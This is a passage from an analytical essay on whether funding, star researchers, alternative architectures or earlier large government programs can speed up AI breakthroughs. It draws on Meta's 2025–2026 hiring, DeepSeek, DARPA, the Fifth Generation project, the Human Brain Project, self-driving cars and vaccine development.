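The matrix A controls how much of the old summary remains, B controls what the new token adds, and C turns the summary into an output y. In Mamba, this update depends on the current token, so the network can store some tokens and ignore others. A text of a million tokens needs a million updates per layer, whereas ordinary attention compares about 500 billion pairs of tokens. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail, so these models are worse at repeating an exact name or number from much earlier in the text.

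Hybrids keep some ordinary attention for this purpose. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers. But MiniMax went back to ordinary attention that year after building a large hybrid. Its engineers reported that the hybrid matched ordinary attention on standard tests but showed weaknesses in complex, multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

**Joint-embedding world models** are the approach of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A system of this kind has an encoder E, which turns a camera image into a list of numbers describing it, and a predictor P. Given the present image x and an action a, training reduces the error in predicting the description of the next image, y:

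error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The system can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves, because it doesn't have to predict every pixel. It plans by trying out possible actions in the predictor and picking those that lead closest to a goal. An encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every image the same description, so researchers have to add a rule that prevents this.

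LeCun's former team at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories then picked up and moved objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a real demonstration, but the system is far from a general-purpose robot. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that newer papers by researchers close to LeCun support the theory behind the approach but show that current models are still brittle.

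V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer, so much of the existing software and hardware could still be useful for LeCun's approach. His approach differs from language models in what the network learns to predict and how it plans.

**Continual reinforcement learning**, which Richard Sutton advocates, would let a system keep learning from its own actions for as long as it runs. The weights of today's language models normally stay fixed after release. One obstacle is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on 2,000 image-sorting tasks in a row, and its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the loss, but the networks tested were far smaller than a frontier model.

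**Neurosymbolic systems** combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to propose proof steps and a proof checker to reject invalid ones. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Supporters of more ambitious versions want the system to build its own explicit concepts and rules. This is much harder outside mathematics because other fields usually have no such checker.

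### Is the concentration a mistake?

The case for concentrating on transformers is strong. Several rival designs match them on many tests, but none has clearly beaten them at the frontier, and a company that switches gives up years of experience and software for a model that may be no better. MiniMax's experience suggests that even equal scores on standard tests can be misleading. Transformers also keep improving, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026. The OECD essay acknowledges that concentration may save people from wasting effort on dead ends.

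On the other hand, a tie may be impressive for a design that far fewer people have worked on. Current scores don't show which designs would improve most with equal effort, just as scores before AlexNet didn't show how much neural networks would improve.

The best choice for the field is also a mix of approaches. Suppose 1,000 people work on transformers and ten on an alternative, and progress in each group is proportional to effort^0.74, where the exponent is a plausible allowance for duplicated work. Moving 50 people from transformers to the alternative slows progress on transformers by about 4% and makes progress on the alternative 3.8 times as fast. The move is worthwhile if the alternative has even a modest chance of becoming important.

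Diversity could shorten both waiting time and development time. New ideas often combine old ones, so a field with more approaches has more to combine. AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with a traditional search method. If transformers stopped improving, an alternative with trained researchers and working software would be ready sooner than one that people had to revive from old papers.

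### Do the alternatives lack money?

Some companies pursuing alternatives to scaled transformers have raised a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hasn't disclosed its methods, so it may not belong in the table.

| Laboratory | Approach | Main funding | Public results when it raised the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $1 billion, Sept 2024; $2 billion, Apr 2025 | None |
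| World Labs | World models of three-dimensional space | About $1 billion, Feb 2026 | Marble, which generates 3D scenes |
| AMI Labs | LeCun's world models | $1.03 billion, Mar 2026 | His team's earlier work at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion, Apr 2026 | None |

Investors will back unproven approaches, and these sums are large enough for serious research. AMI Labs could fund about seven years of R&D compute at MiniMax's rate of $141 million a year.

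They are tiny compared with the rest of the industry, though. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* puts private AI funding at $211 billion in 2025, and its quarterly figures add up to about $488 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The four laboratories raised about $5.1 billion over those 21 months, or 0.7% of the total. The total includes many companies that do no basic research, so a comparison with one frontier laboratory is fairer. AMI's $1.03 billion would have covered Anthropic's compute bill for about ten days in the third quarter of 2026.

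The best-funded alternatives can therefore afford to develop and test their ideas at moderate scale, but not to match a frontier training run and the experiments behind it. After a good demonstration, they would have to raise much more money. They are still at an early stage. AMI's Michael Rabbat said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

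On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to become part of the chipmaker AMD, where World Labs' founder, Fei-Fei Li, will be chief scientist. Its reasons included the need to scale up and get "closer to the hardware". If AMD designs chips around World Labs' methods, the deal could remove one of the transformer's advantages.

The money has gone to people who were already famous, so we can't infer that a little-known researcher with an equally good idea would get any. Even famous researchers don't always attract a billion dollars. Sutton has worked since 2023 with Keen Technologies, which announced $20 million in funding in 2022, about a fiftieth of what AMI raised.

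## Can hiring star researchers buy breakthroughs?

Like investors, Meta has paid for famous researchers. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, the company tried to get back to the frontier that summer by hiring them from its competitors.

### What Meta paid, and for whom

The most famous figure comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's rival OpenAI, who said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is almost six times the median 2024 pay of S&P chief executives, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at $17.1 million.

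Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). But he didn't deny that anyone could earn $100 million. In fuller remarks quoted by Siegler, Bosworth said that a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and that the $100 million was "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that some offers reached $100 million for the first year alone, but Wired gave no source for this. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, called the story of a $100 million sign-on bonus "fake news", according to Asianet Newsable.

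A few leaders were probably each offered around $100 million in total pay, and most recruits much less. Altman and Bosworth both had reason to slant their accounts, since Altman was trying to keep his staff and Bosworth had thousands of employees who weren't getting such offers. A better-documented cost is the $14.3 billion Meta invested in the data company Scale AI, partly to hire its founder, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work.

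Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies in that first wave, and some have already left. Jiahui Yu, one of 11 key recruits named in the memo announcing the laboratory, resigned in August 2026 after 14 months, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). He said he wanted to work on something crucial to humanity's future that few people were exploring. Ruoming Pang, another prominent hire, had also left. Andrew Tulloch, one of the industry's best-paid employees, followed in September, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

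Other researchers are still joining Meta. Luke Metz left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and had joined Meta by August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

### How Meta's models ranked

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. It has changed the index several times, so the rankings in this table are more useful than the scores.

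| Date | Model | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Behind only two Anthropic models |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026, harder index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 17 points behind third place |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), which also reports that Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 a year earlier. The second comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the third from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). For November, Muse Wonder's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and the third-place score of 61 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

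Meta caught up a great deal and kept improving after the first release. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's July model at 53, its August model at 57 and its September model at 61, or 62 for the limited preview, all on the version of the index in use in September.

It is less clear how close Meta got to the top. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the harder index on October 27, Muse Wonder Full led one of its nine tests but wasn't among the top six models overall. New competitors can't fully explain this, because GPT-6 Astra had scored three points below Muse Wonder Full on the old index and came second on the new one. A larger share of the new index relies on private questions or answers, so Meta's models may have been better at familiar public tests than at the work those tests represent. The two versions also cover different skills, which alone could explain the change.

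Even if we accept the best ranking, this is one case with no control group, and Meta changed several things at once. Llama 4 Maverick wasn't a reasoning model and Muse Spark was, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from an idea that OpenAI had put into a product in September 2024. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work and training at a gigawatt-scale data center. While it was hiring, Meta also planned to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). The old staff might have achieved most of the improvement with the same chips and a decision to train a reasoning model.

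### DeepSeek did it without famous recruits

DeepSeek became a leading developer of open models with a different approach to hiring. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had returned to China from abroad. He described his researchers as new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of school.

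Outside evidence mostly supports this. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Though its researchers were young, DeepSeek recruited from a few very selective universities, and some of its core authors already had well-cited work.

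DeepSeek's budget is harder to establish. The technical report for DeepSeek-V3 puts the cost of training at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A $100 million pay package would cover that nearly 18 times. But the figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, and that DeepSeek offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed either number. If both are roughly right, DeepSeek was well funded and paid very well by Chinese standards, so its example shows that a lab can succeed without famous recruits, but not that it can do so without a lot of money.

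DeepSeek has not overtaken the companies that hire stars either. In October 2026 its V4.1 Flash scored 32, which tied for first among models with released weights, but the leading closed model scored 58. DeepSeek has fewer chips than its American rivals, so we can infer little from the gap about the quality of its researchers.

### When higher spending becomes higher pay

Hiring can give one company more researchers without giving the field more. If Meta outbids OpenAI for a researcher, OpenAI has one fewer. The total grows only if higher pay draws new people into the field, and training them takes years.

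Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined the same problem in American government research. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. Using survey data on earnings, he found that increases in federal R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money could be 30% to 50% too high. The higher wages also made research more expensive for companies without government funding.

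Suppose AI laboratories together spend $100 million on 100 researchers, who earn $1 million each, and then double that budget. The result depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. The new number of researchers is

N = 100 × 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

| ε | Researchers | Pay per person | Share of the extra money that goes to raises for the first 100 |
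|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $2 million | 100% |
| 0.25 | 115 | $1.74 million | 74% |
| 1 | 141 | $1.41 million | 41% |
| 4 | 174 | $1.15 million | 15% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the money buys 15% more researchers. If progress is proportional to effort^0.74, the allowance for duplicated work used earlier, progress speeds up by only 11%.

For AI, the elasticity probably starts low and rises. A company can't produce an experienced language model researcher in six months at any price, but high pay attracts students, physicists and mathematicians, and some of them will be useful within a few years. Salaries are also a smaller share of the budget in AI than in Goolsbee's data, about a third of development costs by the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest is mainly spent on compute, and the supply of chips has grown quickly.

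Pay can also distort Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity, which estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by what graduates in general earn. If AI salaries double and nothing else changes, the estimated number of researchers doubles for the same work, so ideas seem to have become harder to find.

### What happens when a star is gone

Companies hire star researchers partly for their effect on colleagues. That effect is hard to measure by studying hires, because stars tend to join groups that are already doing well. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues instead studied what happened after star scientists died unexpectedly, since such a death is unrelated to how well the scientist's collaborators are doing.

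*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared the stars' coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were alive. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The loss depended more on how close their research topics were to the star's than on whether they worked in the same place, which suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas and not just a helpful colleague.

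That effect is real but not huge. For a star with 40 collaborators, it adds up to the output of two or three average collaborators, on top of the star's own work.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found a different effect on whole research areas in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the small areas in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died with similar areas whose stars were still alive. After a star died, the number of papers by the star's collaborators fell by about a fifth. The number by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 9%, and within roughly five years this increase had made up for the loss. The newcomers drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

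Few of the scientists who died had been able to block papers or grants directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because the star and their close collaborators dominated the subject. A company that gathers many stars could have the same problem if junior staff hesitate to propose ideas their famous colleagues don't believe in. This is an inference from biology, and I wouldn't put much weight on it without evidence from AI laboratories. Unlike the scientists who died, AI researchers who leave a company also usually keep working elsewhere, so the field doesn't lose their ideas.

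### Moving, speeding up and creating ideas

There is fairly good evidence that a firm can acquire another firm's insights by hiring its researchers. Companies in Barnett's catalogue adopted their own techniques much faster than outside ones, and hiring a technique's inventor may narrow that gap. Recruits also know things that papers leave out, such as which promising changes failed at scale. Meta's rapid recovery fits this account, though we can't separate the effect of its hiring from that of the new data center.

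Researchers can't take all of that knowledge with them when they change employers. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 leading stock analysts at American investment banks. The performance of those who changed firms fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later. Part of the drop may reflect good luck before the move, because people get offers after unusually good years. But the stars' earlier performance probably also depended on the colleagues and systems at their old firms. Artificial intelligence laboratories seem at least as likely to have this problem, because their researchers rely on private software and large teams.

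Money can also help put an insight into practice faster, mostly by paying for chips and for people who avoid mistakes others have already made. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came out about nine months after Meta set up the laboratory. It still lagged in coding and agent work, and Meta needed several more releases to improve it.

The third possibility is that money creates an insight that nobody would otherwise have had. Meta's rankings can't show whether this happened, because a company can climb a leaderboard using familiar methods. The best evidence I know of comes from biology and concerns freedom as much as pay. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary government grants for specified projects. The institute funds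 people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction.

The Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and almost twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that flopped, and moved further from their earlier subjects. The institute chose its scientists carefully, so the comparison group may not match them on every quality it considered. Still, we'd expect both more hits and more failures if the funding led people to try riskier ideas, and that combination is harder to explain by better selection alone.

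DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention seems to have come about in a similar way. According to Liang, a young researcher had the idea while working out, from personal interest, how attention designs had evolved. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took several months to make it work. Liang also said that anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without approval. The company's money evidently sped up that work. It is less certain that the money made the idea come sooner, since another laboratory might have found something similar a year later.

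There is good evidence that hiring star researchers shortens a company's development time, but the case that it shortens the field's waiting time is weak. The evidence is better for long-term funding that lets people follow their own ideas, though almost none of it comes from AI.

### Do a few people with good judgment matter most?

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that the companies paying researchers enormous sums were betting that only a few algorithmic ideas were missing and that a fairly small number of people could find them. A more modest claim is that a few researchers are much better than their colleagues at choosing what to try.

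The modest version makes economic sense when tests are expensive. Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas, of which ten would help a frontier model, and can afford 20 large tests at $50 million each. If it picks at random, it finds one good idea on average. A researcher whose choices succeed 15% of the time finds three. Finding three at random would take 60 tests, and the extra 40 would cost $2 billion, so a $100 million pay package for that researcher would be cheap by comparison.

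However, this researcher is choosing among existing ideas. Good judgment of this kind shortens development time, but it won't help if nobody has had the necessary idea yet.

We also don't know that anyone is that good. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers each lead five ambitious projects, each with a 20% chance of success. About seven of them would succeed at least four times by luck alone. They would look exceptional, but each of their next projects would still have only a 20% chance of success.

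A laboratory could check this with little effort. Before each batch of large experiments, researchers would write down the probability that each experiment will succeed, and the laboratory would see whether the best forecasters in one batch were also the best in the next. It should also track the ideas that a star rejected, perhaps by giving a small share of compute to a random selection of them, because otherwise nobody would know how many of them were good.

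Because researchers change jobs often, outsiders could also compare teams that suddenly lost a famous researcher with similar teams that didn't, as Azoulay did with deaths. But researchers who quit aren't a random sample, since some leave because a project is failing. Departures forced by visa problems or illness would be cleaner cases, but there may be too few of them.

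## What did earlier large investments in AI breakthroughs produce?

Governments funded programs to achieve breakthroughs in AI long before Meta tried to recruit famous researchers. They announced their goals and budgets in advance, so their programs are a better test of whether money can produce fundamental insights.

| Program | Years | Money spent | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion, about $417 million | Computers that reason from stored knowledge |
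| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like people |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–2023 | €607 million | A computer simulation of the whole human brain |

None of the three reached its main goal, but all of them left something useful behind.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's trade ministry invested in logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find all the grandparents without further instructions. The ministry wanted machines with many processors that could search huge collections of such rules. Shapiro (1992) recalled in an evaluation of the project that the ministry also wanted to show that Japan could do original research.

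The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They built working machines that almost nobody outside the project needed. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the large gains from parallel processing. It said that an economist would have to call the project a total failure so far, but that its long-term effects might be enormous. Logic programming, on which the project was based, is still a niche more than thirty years later.

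Other experts judged the project more favorably, but many had a stake in the outcome. At the evaluation workshop, Shapiro watched one logic programming researcher after another praise the project and urge officials to extend it. A more convincing benefit is that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, according to a 1992 New York Times article summarized by Watkins.

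People usually blame the choice of logic programming and the rapid improvement of ordinary computers, which made specialized machines unnecessary. But faster machines alone wouldn't have been enough, because nobody knew how to express enough knowledge about the world as rules.

### Strategic Computing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" in its plan *Strategic Computing* (1983). The agency wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists.

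DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) aimed for expert systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second, according to *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the program's history. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second. Computers did become fast enough, but the expert systems DARPA wanted were never built. The 475 rules in one well-known medical system had taken 20 person-years to write. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. DARPA hoped better software tools would make the work much faster, but they didn't.

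Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the Strategic Computing program, along with frequent changes of leadership and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987. Gwern argues that management mattered little because the technical problems were too hard at the time. Roland and Shiman reach a similar conclusion, pointing out that good planning could bring together the parts of the Apollo spacecraft because they already existed or were within reach, while Strategic Computing depended on parts that nobody had yet invented.

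DARPA canceled two Strategic Computing projects, the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The navy got two useful planning systems, and another system, DART, helped plan the movement of troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some say DART alone justified everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. The program also paid for parallel computers and for a service that let students and researchers have their own chips made cheaply.

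Speech recognition was another success. By 1989 the Sphinx system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as people talked. In this case the central idea already existed. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* explains that IBM had begun training statistical models on large amounts of text in the 1970s, when most researchers were still writing rules by hand. IBM's mainframe needed a night to process one sentence, but faster computers and better engineering could solve that problem.

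In 1986, when the Japanese program was about four years old and the American one about three, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers. Neural network research then revived largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the leading American centers of AI. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists working on missile defense.

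More government money for neural networks might have shortened their years of neglect, but it would not have come close to eliminating the decades-long delay before modern AI. AlexNet took roughly 5×10^17 operations to train. In May 1991 the fastest of the program's parallel computers set a record of 8.6 billion operations a second, and at that speed the training would have taken almost two years. The images AlexNet learned from also hadn't been collected yet.

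In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts Strategic Computing with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair. Berners-Lee could invent the Web cheaply because it runs on the internet, which grew out of an earlier DARPA network built with public money.

### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2013 that the Human Brain Project could simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The EU and its partners promised €1 billion and eventually provided €607 million. About 500 scientists took part.

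In 2014 Markram and two other leaders cut much of the project's research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and the board replaced the leadership the next year. Critics interviewed in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* mostly blame fragmented research and the lack of a clear scientific question for the project's troubles.

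Better management probably wouldn't have produced the simulation. To simulate a brain cell by cell, researchers need to know how its cells are connected. They didn't finish the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. The project's detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, has about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in the whole brain.

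The scientists produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a set of shared tools and data called EBRAINS. They also began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether personalized brain models can help surgeons find where seizures start. An independent panel judged the project very favorably, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS has an interest in emphasizing the praise.

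The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Roland and Shiman think that government agencies often exaggerate to get funding. If so, comparing a program's results with its announced goals makes research funding look less productive than it is. Even so, none of these three programs produced the central insight it needed.

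### Self-driving cars

With self-driving cars, by contrast, convincing demonstrations came early and most of the remaining work was to make the cars reliable. DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a $1 million prize for a 142-mile race across the desert. The best vehicle went about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock city with other traffic. Google hired leading members of the winning teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

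Companies were soon forecasting self-driving cars much earlier than they could deliver them. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. Cruise, owned by General Motors, planned to open a robotaxi service in 2019, and in April of that year Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

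A 132-mile demonstration provides very little evidence about safety, because human drivers rarely crash. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles. The company puts the reduction at 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that human drivers would have about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, or about one every 263,000 miles, compared with 185 for Waymo.

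Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars are at least that safe. Even if they have no injury crashes at all, they must drive m miles, where

e^(−m/263,000) = 0.05,

so m is about 790,000. That is 6,000 times the length of the 2005 race. For deaths, which happen about once every 80 million miles in the United States, the company would need some 240 million miles without one. Any large change to the software makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. A company with more money can run more cars at once, but it still has to find the rare situations that confuse them and fix each problem without causing new ones.

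By 2022 companies had invested about $100 billion in self-driving vehicles, according to the consulting firm McKinsey. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions, closed that year. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

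Waymo provided over 14 million trips in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). The Miami Herald reported 500,000 trips a week in the spring of 2026. The figure was still only somewhat higher in mid-November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so Waymo will probably miss its target.

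Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). On November 11, 2026, California banned its cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such halt of the year. In May, the company had recalled about 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads.

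The crash figures could be right despite the ban. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But those averages mostly reflect ordinary driving. A car can be much safer than a person overall and still be dangerous around roadworks, and a regulator can act before anyone is hurt there.

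Self-driving cars therefore suggest that money does not necessarily make development fast once a demonstration works. The evidence is weaker because some of the delay after 2007 was a wait for better methods. Deep learning greatly improved the cars' ability to recognize their surroundings after 2012. But neither Cruise nor Argo AI lasted, although both had deep learning and billions of dollars.

### Two successes

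OpenAI got much better results from scaling. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a few plausible paragraphs but often became incoherent. OpenAI kept the same basic design and trained larger models on more text, helped by a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that year. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. It came out four years after GPT-2 and scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

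The transformer and the method of training it to predict text already existed when OpenAI made this bet. The company also had good evidence that scaling would keep working. It predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Besides scale, ChatGPT and GPT-4 required training on human feedback, a method that researchers had been developing since 2017.

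Outside AI, the best-known recent success is Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020 to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The government committed about $18 billion to it by the end of the year. The program supported several kinds of vaccine in case some failed, and paid companies to manufacture doses during trials. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they build up production, because they may have to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails.

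Regulators authorized two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the program began. Previous vaccines had typically taken many years to develop. Pfizer developed one of the two authorized vaccines without the program's research money, though it had a government order worth almost $2 billion. Manufacturers had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, compared with the original goal of 300 million.

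The main ideas were older than the program. Researchers had learned in 2005 how to keep messenger RNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, from provoking a harmful immune reaction. They had also learned from work on related viruses which protein to target and how to stabilize it. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence and began testing it on people in March, two months before Warp Speed began.

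For comparison, the US health secretary hoped in 1984 to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent billions of dollars on the search, but there is still no licensed vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system, and nobody has found a reliable way to make the body produce antibodies against its many variants.

### Does money work once the central idea exists?

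The cases suggest that it often does, but not always.

| Case | What already worked | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Programs with up to a few thousand rules | A practical way to encode far more knowledge | DARPA gave up its main goal |
| Speech recognition | Statistical models at IBM | Speed | A usable system by 1989 |
| Brain simulation | Models of small pieces of brain | A map of how human brain cells connect | An atlas, but no simulation |
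| Self-driving cars | Demonstrations on closed courses | Reliability in rare situations | 13 years from the mock city to public service |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Transformers trained to predict text | Scale and better post-training | Four years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Vaccine designs and early laboratory evidence | Large trials and factories | Seven months |

Self-driving cars are the clearest exception to the pattern of money and a working demonstration bringing rapid deployment. There are also exceptions where money helped produce the idea. Google was already rich when its researchers invented the transformer. Researchers discovered how well GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt only because OpenAI had paid to train such a large model.

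The three government programs also tested only one way of funding ideas, because each committed early to a particular approach and promised a particular result. The Hughes scientists, who had years of funding and could change direction, produced unusually influential work, and Google's transformer team had similar freedom. The programs' failures are therefore better evidence against funding a breakthrough specified in advance than against funding research in general. The programs were also small by current standards. Ignoring inflation, their three budgets together would have paid for about three weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

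A more serious problem is that we chose these cases knowing how they turned out, which makes it easy to decide afterward that the central idea existed in the successes and was missing in the failures. That rule is useless to an investor unless it can be applied in advance. In 1983, DARPA's managers thought that expert systems were ready, and they had working examples to support that view.

A better sign is whether small versions improve at a reasonable cost as they grow, which people can check in advance. OpenAI could measure how its models' error fell with more compute. DARPA could have seen that rules were taking too much labor to write. California's records showed that test drivers in Google's self-driving cars had to take control 341 times in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015, or once every 1,244 miles. Most of those incidents wouldn't have led to a crash, but they were frequent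 enough that people should have doubted the cars were two years from general use.

Researchers could test whether early results predict the success of large projects by collecting past proposals, including forgotten ones, and hiding the outcomes from experts. The experts would judge from the evidence available at the time whether a small version worked and how quickly it was improving. If their judgments predicted which projects met their goals, that would be much better evidence than a handful of famous cases.

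## Can AI systems do the work of extra researchers?

A laboratory that wants more researchers has to outbid its rivals or wait years for new ones to be trained. If AI systems could do the research, the laboratory could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers by renting more chips. The best evidence that computing power can produce new insights comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI systems solved several famous problems in the autumn of 2026.

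### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

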